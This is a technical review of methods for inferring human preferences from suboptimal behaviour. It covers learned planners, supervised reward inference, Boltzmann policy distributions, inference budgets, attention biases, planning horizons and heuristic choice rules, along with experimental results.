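The weights on future values act as discounted transition probabilities. Suppose an attempt to move right succeeds 80% of the time, and the person ends up in the square above 10% of the time and the square below 10% of the time. Ignoring discounting, an accurate filter puts 0.8 on the square to the right and 0.1 on each of the squares above and below. A filter with weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 would describe an overconfident person. The observer doesn't have to specify overconfidence in advance, because training fits the weights to reproduce the behaviour as closely as possible.

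Tamar and colleagues trained their network on examples of optimal routes. The network then reached the goal on 99.3% of new 16 by 16 maps, compared with 87.6% for an ordinary convolutional network.

Each repetition carries information about a reward roughly one square further, so the number of repetitions sets the planning depth. Tamar and colleagues used 20 repetitions on 16 by 16 maps in one experiment. Shah and colleagues used ten on 14 by 14 grids, where opposite corners are 26 moves apart even without walls. Shah told Filan that he thought ten was too few for exact value iteration. When the network was learning badly, Shah worked out by hand what its weights should be and found that his design could not represent them. Adding a convolutional layer made it work much better.

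*Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that, in one of its tests, a value iteration network often got trapped in a local minimum of its value function and did not move.

### Fitting the planner and the reward

The observer measures the fit between the network and the person with the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{s,a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln f_\theta(a \mid s;\, w, R)$$

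Here $\pi$ is the person's policy and $f_\theta$ is the network, which has weights $\theta$ and receives a map $w$ and a reward function $R$. Gradient descent can lower this loss by changing the weights, the rewards, or both.

Suppose a planner has a single weight $\theta$, and the log odds that a person goes left rather than right are $\theta d$, where $d$ is how much better left is. The observer first estimates $\theta$ in a task where they know that $d = 2$. The person goes left 73% of the time, so the log odds are 1 and $\theta = 0.5$. In a new task the person goes left 88% of the time, so the log odds are 2. With $\theta$ fixed at 0.5, the observer infers that $d = 4$.

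If the observer does not know $d$ in any task, the choices determine only the product $\theta d$. The pairs (0.5, 4), (1, 2) and (−0.5, −4) fit the 88% equally well, and the last one reverses the preference.

Algorithm 1, the known-rewards method, follows the two steps of the example:

1. Train the planner on the environments where the observer knows the rewards.
2. Freeze the planner, and find the rewards that make it reproduce the person's policies in the other environments.

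Algorithm 2, the near-optimal method, does not use any known rewards of the person:

1. Generate random maps and reward functions.
2. Compute the optimal policy for each.
3. Train the planner to imitate these policies.
4. Freeze the planner, and find a first estimate of the rewards behind the person's behaviour.
5. Starting from this planner and these rewards, adjust both together to fit the person's policies more closely.
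6. Return the rewards.

The assumption that people are close to optimal serves only as a starting point. Filan objected that the strength of this assumption then depends on incidental details, such as how long training lasts and how large each adjustment is. He suggested instead penalising the network for moving away from the optimal weights, and Shah agreed that this seemed better.

The starting point also limits what the near-optimal method can correct. If the method started from $\theta = 1$ in the one-weight example, it would infer $d = 2$, which has the right direction but the wrong size. Because these values already fit the behaviour perfectly, joint adjustment would change nothing. Joint adjustment can correct a bias only if the optimal planner fails to fit the behaviour, which is more likely when one planner has to fit thousands of policies.

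Starting from near-optimal behaviour can also reduce the data needed. *Optimal Behavior Prior* assumes only that people act closer to optimally than to randomly. Models of human behaviour that started from optimal behaviour needed far less human data and generalised to new environments, because they only had to learn how people depart from it.

### Twelve simulated people

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on random 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. The simulated people were

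- optimal;
- naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters;
- short-sighted;
- overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would work.

Each of these six also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, which makes twelve in all. The researchers ran every test ten times and averaged the results.

The observer received 8,000 demonstrations from one of these people at a time. The known-rewards method used 7,000 of them, with their rewards, to train the planner, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The near-optimal method received all 8,000 without rewards and simulated another 7,000 policies from an optimal agent. Each demonstration was a complete policy, giving the person's action on every square. At least half of the 196 squares were open, so the demonstrations contained at least 784,000 choices, far more than anyone is likely to collect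 from a real person.

For comparison, two other observers made fixed assumptions, one that the person was optimal and the other that the person was Boltzmann-rational. They used the same kind of network, each trained on simulated people who fitted its assumption, so that they had the same approximation errors.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column below gives the average scores, and the other two split them by whether the person's choices were noisy.

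| Observer | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-rewards method | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Near-optimal method | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Joint training without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Both methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. Shah told Filan he was surprised that known rewards helped so little, because he had expected them to give the observer a firm basis for learning the biases.

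### Good predictions with useless rewards

The last row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, scoring 2.6% for each of the twelve people. The plans made from these rewards apparently did not depend on whose behaviour the network had seen.

The same network also predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues kept the rewards the same, moved the walls, and checked how often each observer predicted the person's next action. For the optimal person, joint training without the start was right 72.4% of the time, and the known-rewards method 62.0%. An exact planner that assumes optimality predicted only 25.7% of the actions, not much better than guessing among the five possible actions, yet planning with the rewards it inferred achieved 98.1% of the maximum reward.

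Part of the reason is that several actions are often equally good, so an observer can know exactly what someone wants and still not know which action they will take. Joint training can also store the rewards in any form its own planner can use. The rewards and planner then predict well together, but the rewards don't work with a different planner. An observer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted actions would have ended up with nearly useless rewards.

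### Does approximation cost more than learning gains?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They measured this loss on the optimal person. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards method. The paper's text lists 86.2% for the near-optimal method, but in the full results that figure belongs to a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn. The joint training that the method actually uses recovered 88.5%. The loss is about ten points with either figure.

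Assuming optimality is certain to be correct only for an optimal person. The conclusion does not follow from the averages, because across all twelve people the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, well below both learned planners and even below the network based on an assumption of Boltzmann rationality.

It does hold for people whose choices contain no noise. The exact planner was the wrong model for all five biased people in this group, but the rewards inferred with it still earned 95.3% on average. Assuming the wrong planner therefore lowered the result by about three points, while using a network lowered it by about ten.

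This also means the biases had little chance to affect the score. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased person who takes a strange route to the best square and stays there still shows the observer where it is. A test that required inferring the relative values of several squares might have given a different result.

For people with noisy choices, the exact planner averaged 48.1% and the two learned planners averaged 92.5% and 85.8%. The obvious comparison is with an exact planner that includes the right amount of noise, which needs only one more parameter. Shah and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the experiment does not show whether a learned planner would do better.

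### Did the networks learn biases or just noise?

Joint adjustment is the only difference between the near-optimal method and the observer that assumes optimality. It raised the average from 67.0% to 86.4%, but almost all of this gain came from people with noisy choices. For the others, the score rose only from 86.6% to 87.0%. Even for people with noisy choices, the near-optimal method was only one point better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The method seems to have learned mostly whether a person's choices were noisy, which is useful but different from discovering a bias.

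The known-rewards method provides better evidence that a network can learn a bias nobody has named. It scored 98.5% for noisy naive hyperbolic discounters and 98.8% for noisy sophisticated ones, while the observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality scored 77.3% and 74.5%. For noisy overconfident people, it scored 79.2%, below that observer's 84.1%, even though a filter can represent overconfidence fairly directly.

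It also did better with noise than without. Later work by Chan and colleagues suggests this is because noisy choices show how much better one option is than another.

### Shah's later assessment

When Shah started the project, he thought that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and that the main task was therefore to give it the right one. By the time Filan interviewed him, he no longer believed this, and he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work. He still expected AI systems to infer preferences as part of helping people, but mainly by asking questions, reading, and checking their plans with the user. He was "not at all convinced" that the 2019 paper would matter for aligning advanced AI.

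He had also become more sympathetic to Boltzmann rationality. In his view, a model of a person mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. He accepted that Boltzmann rationality would probably still lead to the wrong reward when people make systematic mistakes.

He also discussed the limitation that the simulated people always had an accurate map. Filan pointed out that many human biases are mistakes about what the world is like. The network can learn a distorted version of how moves work, but the distortion is the same in every environment, so it could not represent someone who misreads one particular map.

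Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases, and expect their algorithms to improve as differentiable planners do. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) has since extended their planner's architecture to hundreds of times the depth they used.

### Learning the reward without a planner

Like the known-rewards method, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) starts from examples of behaviour with known rewards. But it trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, instead of learning a planner and running it in reverse.

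They repeated the gridworld experiment with 30 trials, reusing the original code for the earlier methods where they could. For all twelve kinds of people, the direct network came close to the maximum score and matched or beat the known-rewards method. This supports Shah and colleagues' view that the planner was the bottleneck, because the behaviour contained enough information to find nearly all of the reward and the value iteration network had failed to extract it.

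Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. If a gesture accompanied a reward of 10 in 70% of training examples and 0 in the rest, the network would infer a reward of 7. Planning with this average achieves the highest expected reward possible using only the information in the behaviour.

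The behaviour does not need to be a serious attempt at the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, a robot trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

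In another experiment, the arm drew a circle around a point on the opposite side from the goal. An observer who assumed the arm was acting near-optimally would look for the goal in the wrong place. The direct network can learn to reverse the error because the known rewards show where the goals were.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with rewards for 10,000 sampled states. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score on the circling demonstrations fell from 0.93 to 0.50 when the arm only had to reach the goal, and from 0.78 to 0.02 when it also had to carry the object. If the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the robot sometimes exploited places where the inferred reward was too high.

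The method also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. This is a version of Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks. If someone stopped making a familiar mistake, the network would keep correcting for it and misinterpret their behaviour. All the demonstrations came from programs, so the experiments do not show how consistent real people are.

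Schwarzer and colleagues thus infer what someone wants without learning how they decide. This is enough for an assistant that will face similar tasks with similar people. But their method does not show a psychologist what the person's biases are, and it cannot predict what the person would do with a different reward function.

### A distribution over policies

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) kept a model of the person but made it much less specific. They noticed that people's mistakes tend to be consistent. In their example, someone walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer knows that the person only wants to arrive quickly, Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as a separate random draw.

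Their model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards from following policy $\pi$. Better policies are more likely, but a person has one policy and keeps to it. Each action therefore tells the observer something about later ones.

A simplified version shows how quickly the prediction can change. Suppose each person has a usual route, A, B or C, which they take 90% of the time, and they take each of the other two 5% of the time. Before seeing a person's choices, the observer thinks there is a 70% chance that their usual route is B, 20% that it is A and 10% that it is C. The predicted chance that the person takes A is then 22%. It rises to 75% after they take A once, and to 90% after they take it four days in a row.

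The observer does not need to name a bias, because a policy can differ from the optimal one in any consistent way. But the formula still assumes that people are close to optimal with high probability, much as the near-optimal method does.

Laidlaw and Dragan had too many policies to list, so they trained a network that turns a string of random numbers into a policy. They trained it to produce policies that earn high rewards and used a second network to penalise a lack of variety. They then sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a sequence model on the results to predict a player's next action from the previous ones.

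The researchers tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it had learned only from the rules, the reward function and what the player had done so far in a game of about three minutes. Players did nothing at most time steps, and Boltzmann rationality predicted better when the researchers left those steps out.

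Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward function and left reward inference to future work. They expect better predictions to lead to better inferred rewards. Shah and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because the network that predicted best in their experiments inferred nearly worthless rewards. However, that network learned its own planner, while the Boltzmann policy distribution fixes in advance how rewards affect behaviour.

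It might also help by stopping an observer from counting one habit as several independent choices. Suppose one of two routes, A or B, is better by 1, and the person takes A four days in a row. With a constant of 1, Boltzmann rationality makes each choice of A 2.7 times as likely if A is better than if B is, so four independent choices give odds of 55 to 1 that the person prefers A. If the person instead chose a route once and stuck to it, with the same odds of choosing the better one, four days of A are no more informative than one, and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1.

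Treating policies as fixed also ignores that people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that Laidlaw and Dragan, like others who model suboptimal people, assume that behaviour does not change over time. But someone who tries route B on the fifth day and keeps using it has probably learned something, and their later choices are better evidence of what they want.

### Letting noise vary between situations

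A smaller change to the standard model lets the amount of noise depend on the situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state, so a person can be more careful in some states than in others. The observer does not have to specify in advance where the mistakes happen.

This flexibility makes the strength of a preference harder to infer, because noise and reward size can now trade off separately in each state. Even the relative strength of two preferences can be uncertain. As with a single positive constant, the more frequent action still counts as the better one, so the model cannot represent someone who usually makes the wrong choice in a particular state.

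*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes the related criticism that earlier work, including that of Shah and colleagues, treats rationality as a property of the situation rather than of the particular response. If most people fall for a trick question, giving every answer to it less weight also discounts the answers of those who saw through it. The criticism seems to apply more to a model like Lerner's than to a learned planner, which can give each action its own probability. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fixes the form of the bias as limited attention before estimating it from behaviour.

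## Can limits on search, attention and foresight be inferred from behaviour?

A neural network that learns a planner from scratch needs far more data than one person can supply. An observer can instead fix the general form of the decision algorithm and learn only how far each person runs it or what they apply it to, which leaves just a few numbers to estimate per person. For example, the observer might assume that people search ahead, and then infer how many steps they search.

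The approach draws on computational rationality, which *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes as the view that apparently irrational behaviour comes from rational techniques run with limited resources. That paper models limited memory, while the work below models limits on search, attention and foresight. All of this work still depends on the observer's normative assumption that someone who fails to look further has reached a limit and is not expressing a preference.

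### Searches that stop early

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person who can walk to a blue star or an orange star. When both are easy to find, the person goes to the orange one. When the route to the orange star is just as short as before but harder to find, the person goes to the blue one. Boltzmann rationality cannot explain the switch, because it makes each choice depend only on the options' true values, which are the same in both cases.

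Their explanation is a hidden number, the inference budget, which sets how long the person searches. Each time the person acts, they draw a budget $b$ from their own distribution, search for that long, and choose using whatever they have found. The observer cannot see the budget and so averages over the possibilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b \mid \eta)\; \pi(a \mid s;\, R, b)$$

Here $\eta$ describes the person's distribution of budgets, and $\pi$ is the policy produced by a search of length $b$ with reward function $R$. The observer looks for the $R$ and $\eta$ that make the observed actions most probable.

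Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for every budget by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and still give a usable answer. Each step builds on the one before, so a 20-step search also produces the results for all the shorter budgets. Separate searches for budgets of 1 to 20 steps would take 210 steps in total, instead of 20.

Suppose someone can turn left to an option worth 1, one step away, or right to an option worth 3, three steps away. Their Boltzmann constant is 1, and they search either one or three steps ahead. If they search one step, they find nothing on the right, so they compare 1 with 0 and go left 73% of the time. If they search three steps, they compare 1 with 3 and go left 12% of the time. If an observer knows both values and sees the person go left 60% of the time, the person must have searched only one step in 79% of their choices.

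An observer who doesn't know the values could also explain the 60% by supposing that the person always searches far enough and slightly prefers the left option. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer can watch the person choose when both options are one step away. Someone who prefers the left option will still take it 60% of the time, whereas someone who had been stopping too early will now take it only 12% of the time. This test works only if the person wants the same things in both situations. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they use exclusion restrictions to separate present bias from ordinary discounting.

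### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each carrying a different reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and headed for the most promising square they could reach. The budget model predicted 44% of their actions in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted constant and 16% for a model that assumed every agent searched 20 steps.

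These agents followed the same model that the observer fitted, so the result shows that the fitting works under ideal conditions, not that people search this way. The observer recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted Boltzmann constants hardly differed between an agent that looked one step ahead and one that looked 20. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards. Some errors were probably unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random, but if that explanation is right, the observer inferred the agents' budgets more accurately than their rewards.

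The second test used records of 948 games between pairs of people, in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker uses whatever word fits the colour. A speaker who thinks further ahead considers how the listener will interpret the word, and might call a purplish patch "blue" because another patch is more purple. The budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning.

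The budget model was no better than the Boltzmann model at working out which colour the speaker meant. It was right 84.0% of the time against 83.9% with players grouped by skill, and 82.7% against 83.5% with games grouped by difficulty. A model with no such reasoning was right 83.3% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The inferred budgets were more informative. The weakest pairs looked entirely literal, stronger pairs looked like a mixture, and speakers seemed to think about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart.

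For chess, the model used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from chess and Go programs that explores possible continuations one position at a time. The budget is the number of positions explored. The researchers trained a network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and judge positions, then fitted budgets to a smaller set of games. With players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 42.06% for the network without search. The main competing model, which kept the length of the search fixed and varied how far players trusted their first instinct, predicted 43.77%, or about 48 fewer correct predictions than the budget model in a test of 12,040 moves.

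The budgets are better evidence than these small gains. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The method did not impose this pattern, because the researchers estimated a separate distribution for each group.

The human data do not test reward inference, however. The goals were already known, since speakers want to be understood and chess players want to win. Only the simulated mazes required the observer to infer the goal and the limit together.

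### Planning with only some objects in mind

People also simplify a problem before they start to plan. A driver who is about to overtake has to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can safely ignore a car parked by the roadside. Banerjee and colleagues, in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model the driver as choosing a set of objects $C$ to keep in mind and then planning as if nothing else were there. Before any bias, the worth of a set is

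$$\mathrm{VOR}(s, C) = V(s, \pi_C) - |C|$$

where $\pi_C$ is the best policy for someone who is aware only of the objects in $C$, $V(s,\pi_C)$ is what that policy actually earns in the real situation, and $|C|$ is the number of objects. Each object therefore costs one unit of effort. Leaving out the car in the passing lane risks a crash, which lowers $V$. Including the parked car adds a cost of 1 and changes nothing else.

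Habits and eye-catching objects also affect attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice automatically, and someone from southern California may overlook it. Each type of object $i$ therefore has a weight $\lambda_i$, which is positive if the driver tends to notice such objects and negative if the driver tends to ignore them:

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\mathrm{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

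Here $n_i(C)$ is the number of objects of type $i$ in the set. The observer sees only the driving, so for each possible set it multiplies the probability that the driver had that set in mind by the probability of the observed actions given the set, and adds up the products. The best estimate of the weights maximizes this total.

The model is odd if taken literally, because a driver would have to evaluate the parked car before deciding to ignore it. It makes more sense as a description of where people have learned from experience to look.

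### Which attentional biases can be recovered

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a simulated driver receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the drive. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. The researchers created 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each across 25 scenes.

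The observer recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was much less accurate for parked cars. Banerjee and colleagues explain that ignoring a parked car can have such bad consequences that the value of noticing it outweighs the bias.

If noticing an object saves the driver $v$, the log odds of noticing it are $v - 1 + \lambda$. For example, noticing a cone might save 10, and noticing a parked car might save 200 (the penalty plus the lost reward for reaching the goal).

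| Weight $\lambda$ | Log odds of noticing the cone | Log odds of noticing the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 199 |
| −20 | −11 | 179 |
| −50 | −41 | 149 |

A weight of −20 is enough to make the driver ignore the cone almost every time. The driver almost certainly notices the parked car at all three weights, so an observer cannot tell from their driving which weight is correct. This is reassuring for safety, because high stakes suppress the biases that stay hidden, but the observer could not use these drives to predict what the driver would do at lower stakes.

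The researchers then checked whether standard IRL could explain the same kind of behaviour with a suitable reward function. They simulated 100 drives by someone with a moderate tendency to ignore ice, who drove over each of two icy patches about equally often. They gave the IRL observer the true rewards for the goal, cones and parked cars, and let it adjust the driver's noise and discount rate. It could also add a bonus for driving on ice, which can represent a liking for ice but not a failure to notice it. The best fit was a much noisier driver who drove over the first patch, mostly avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

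The last test used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that involved merging, lane changes and giving way. Other vehicles followed the paths real drivers had taken. The simulated driver was a network trained to drive in any scene, and the researchers limited its attention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles. This also kept the calculation manageable, because a scene with 15 vehicles has 32,768 possible sets of vehicles but only 15 sets of one. The biases concerned the vehicle's position, its heading, and whether it was coming closer.

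The observer reliably recovered the biases of 215 such drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving. This figure applies to drivers who behave exactly as the model assumes, including keeping the same vehicle in mind for a whole nine-second drive. The researchers did not test the method on human driving. They also gave the observer the true reward function and the list of possible biases, so the experiments show that it can infer how a driver's attention works when the driver's goals are already known.

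*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* addresses the harder case in which the observer knows neither the person's reward nor what the person knows. It simulated a person in three mazes who didn't know that there were shortcuts through the walls. The person could reach their preferred goal without a shortcut in only one maze, so they went to the other goal in the remaining two. An observer that inferred only the reward was confident that the person preferred the goal they had visited more often. An observer that also inferred what the person knew got the preference right. Someone who preferred the more visited goal would have gone there in all three mazes, and someone who knew about the shortcuts would have used them, so the person must have preferred the less visited goal and didn't know about the shortcuts.

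### A short horizon is not steep discounting

Someone who neglects the future may be looking only a few steps ahead, or they may see the whole future but give later rewards little weight. Researchers often use the discount rate to represent both, but the two lead to different choices. The table compares a person who looks five steps ahead without discounting with one who looks ahead without limit but halves the value of a reward for each step of delay.

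| Choice | Looks five steps ahead | Discount rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now, or 2 in three steps | Waits, comparing 1 with 2 | Takes 1, comparing 1 with 0.25 |
| 1 now, or 5,000 in ten steps | Takes 1, comparing 1 with 0 | Waits, comparing 1 with 4.9 |

No discount rate can reproduce the short-sighted person's choices, because waiting for the 2 requires a rate above 0.79 and refusing the 5,000 requires one below 0.43. Kim and colleagues prove this more generally. A horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it, whereas exponential discounting shrinks the weight at every step but never to zero.

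Whether someone has limited foresight or discounts steeply affects how to help them. The person who looks five steps ahead has overlooked the later reward of 5,000 and would probably be glad to hear about it. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an assistant that knew someone's planning budget could give them a hint at the start of a route. Someone who discounts steeply may know about the reward and still not want to wait, so a hint would not change their choice.

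Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, use discount rates to represent how far ahead people plan. They study several people who share a reward function but have different discount rates. In their intensive care example, some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, which would suggest that these doctors give more priority to immediate changes in the patient's state.

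Yao and colleagues prove that, in a Boltzmann-style model, an observer who assumes the wrong discount rates will find either no reward function that explains everyone's behaviour or exactly one, up to a constant, which may be wrong. The observer can tell that something is wrong if no reward function fits, but not if the wrong one fits perfectly. In their experiments with more than two people, only a small range of discount rates allowed any reward function to fit, so the observer could often identify both the rates and the reward function. This depends on everyone wanting the same thing. If the doctors had different goals, the observer could mistake a difference in values for a difference in patience.

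Other patterns of discounting make the problem worse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. The paper is mainly about hyperbolic discounting, but its results also cover other non-exponential patterns. A fixed horizon seems to be one of these, since it gives full weight to near rewards and none to distant ones.

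### Foresight that changes with the situation

Google Maps already uses a limited horizon to learn route preferences. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) treats the horizon as a setting that engineers adjust to balance simple planning, which takes less computation, against more robust planning, which takes more. According to Kim and colleagues, a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. Their own method lets planning depth change from moment to moment.

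It builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to imitate a person and a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the person is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The classifier learns $r$, which the policy uses as its reward. Kim and colleagues train four policies that share one $r$ but have different planning depths. A policy of depth $h$ adds up the rewards over $h$ steps and uses a learned estimate of later rewards. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians crossing a simulated road. For drivers on a simulated highway, they range from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

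The researchers then freeze the policies and train another network to decide how much weight $w_h(s)$ each depth should get in each situation:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_h w_h(s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

The learned estimate covers rewards beyond these depths, so they are not strict horizons like the one in the table above. Kim and colleagues point out that if the estimate were exact, the expected advantage of each action would be the same at every depth. The depth therefore affects behaviour only because the estimate is imperfect, and they describe the depth as a proxy for foresight.

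The improvement in predicting people's actions was described earlier. Comparisons with simpler versions of the method show where it came from:

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

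Most of the gain for pedestrians came from using a single limited depth, while almost half of the gain for drivers came from letting the depth change with the situation. The driver result is therefore better evidence for the main idea.

However, accuracy is a poor measure for the highway task. Drivers did nothing in 79.4% of the moments used for testing, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have beaten every method in the table. The probability each method assigned to what people did is more informative. Its geometric mean was 22% for the full method and 1.2% for standard adversarial IRL. For pedestrians, it was 21% for the full method and less than one in a million for the standard one. The standard method often assigned almost all the probability to the wrong action, while the full method was much less overconfident.

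### Does inferred depth describe the person?

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaire responses. Among pedestrians, planning depth varied less in more anxious people, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for performance in the game.

They also simulated pedestrians who used the same mixture of depths in every situation, and refitted the weights to the simulated behaviour. The correlation with anxiety was still −0.24, so the original correlation could come from people's overall mixture of depths rather than from how they adapted their depth to the situation.

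Pedestrians seemed to plan less deeply when a car was near, while drivers seemed to plan more deeply when they were close to the vehicle ahead. Among drivers, the size of this shift correlated at 0.42 with motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, after the researchers controlled for performance. But when they retrained the method on the same data, drivers' shifts in one run correlated at only about 0.2 with their shifts in another, which is too unstable to say much about any one driver. People whose choices become more erratic near other cars could also appear to change their planning depth when it has stayed the same.

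These results are weaker than the chess results, where budgets rose consistently with ratings and time limits. Kim and colleagues suggest testing their measure directly, for example by varying the time pressure on the same person.

### Better predictions with almost the same rewards

The new method predicted people's actions much better than standard adversarial IRL but inferred nearly the same rewards. If the standard method was wrong about what people wanted, the new one was probably wrong in much the same way.

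The reverse problem can also occur, where the reward merely restates the behaviour. The classifier cannot distinguish the policy from the person when the policy matches the person's and $e^{r(s,a)} = \pi(a \mid s)$. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Rawat and Rust warned about this solution. Standard adversarial IRL includes an extra term, a potential like the one described earlier, that can account for part of the difference between rewards and behaviour. Kim and colleagues removed this term to keep estimates of the distant future out of the shared reward.

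Their results suggest that the learned reward did not simply copy behaviour. They divided the pedestrians' situations into ten groups by whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. The learned reward favoured walking forward over waiting in all ten groups, but people waited more often than they walked forward in six of them. We would expect this of people who want to cross but wait because a car is coming. The game itself also gave the policies bonuses for crossing quickly and penalties for collisions, so the learned reward was only part of their objective.

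Kim and colleagues treat the learned reward as a description of a person's values in one environment, not as the true reward, and do not use it to predict behaviour in other environments. The learned reward could be checked against the game's official score, which determined part of the pedestrians' pay. Pedestrians gained points for progress and for time left at the end, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the colour of the car. A learned reward that ranked the three kinds of collision in the wrong order would be hard to defend, even if the method predicted accurately where people walked.

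## Can the rules people use to compare options be learned from their answers?

A person deciding which of two patients should get a kidney has to combine several facts about each patient into one choice, but doesn't have to plan a series of actions. People combine these facts in different ways. Many preference models learn from choices like this, including the reward models that developers use to train language models.

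The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score $r$ and sets the probability of choosing A over B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the Boltzmann formula for two options with a constant of 1. It doesn't specify how to compute the scores. If each option is described by a list of features, researchers often use a weighted sum, such as 0.5 for each decade of life that a transplant would add plus 0.3 for each dependent. A Bradley-Terry model with this kind of score is logistic regression, a common statistical method.

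Psychologists have found that people often use heuristics instead, which are rules that ignore some of the information to save time or effort:

- Tallying counts the features that favour each option and picks the option with more.
- Take-the-best goes through the features in order of importance and decides on the first one that differs.
- A threshold rule asks only whether a feature passes a cut-off, such as more than six years on the waiting list.

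Suppose patient A has two dependents, would gain 10 years of life and has waited 3 years, while patient B has one dependent, would gain 12 years and has waited 5. Someone who uses tallying picks B, who is better on two of the three features. Someone who uses take-the-best and considers dependents first picks A. But if they check only whether a patient has any dependents, the patients tie on that feature, so they move on to years of life and pick B.

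### The rules people report

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined advising a hospital on who should get a kidney and talked through three pairs of patients. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. One of the three compared a patient with one child to a patient with two and said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

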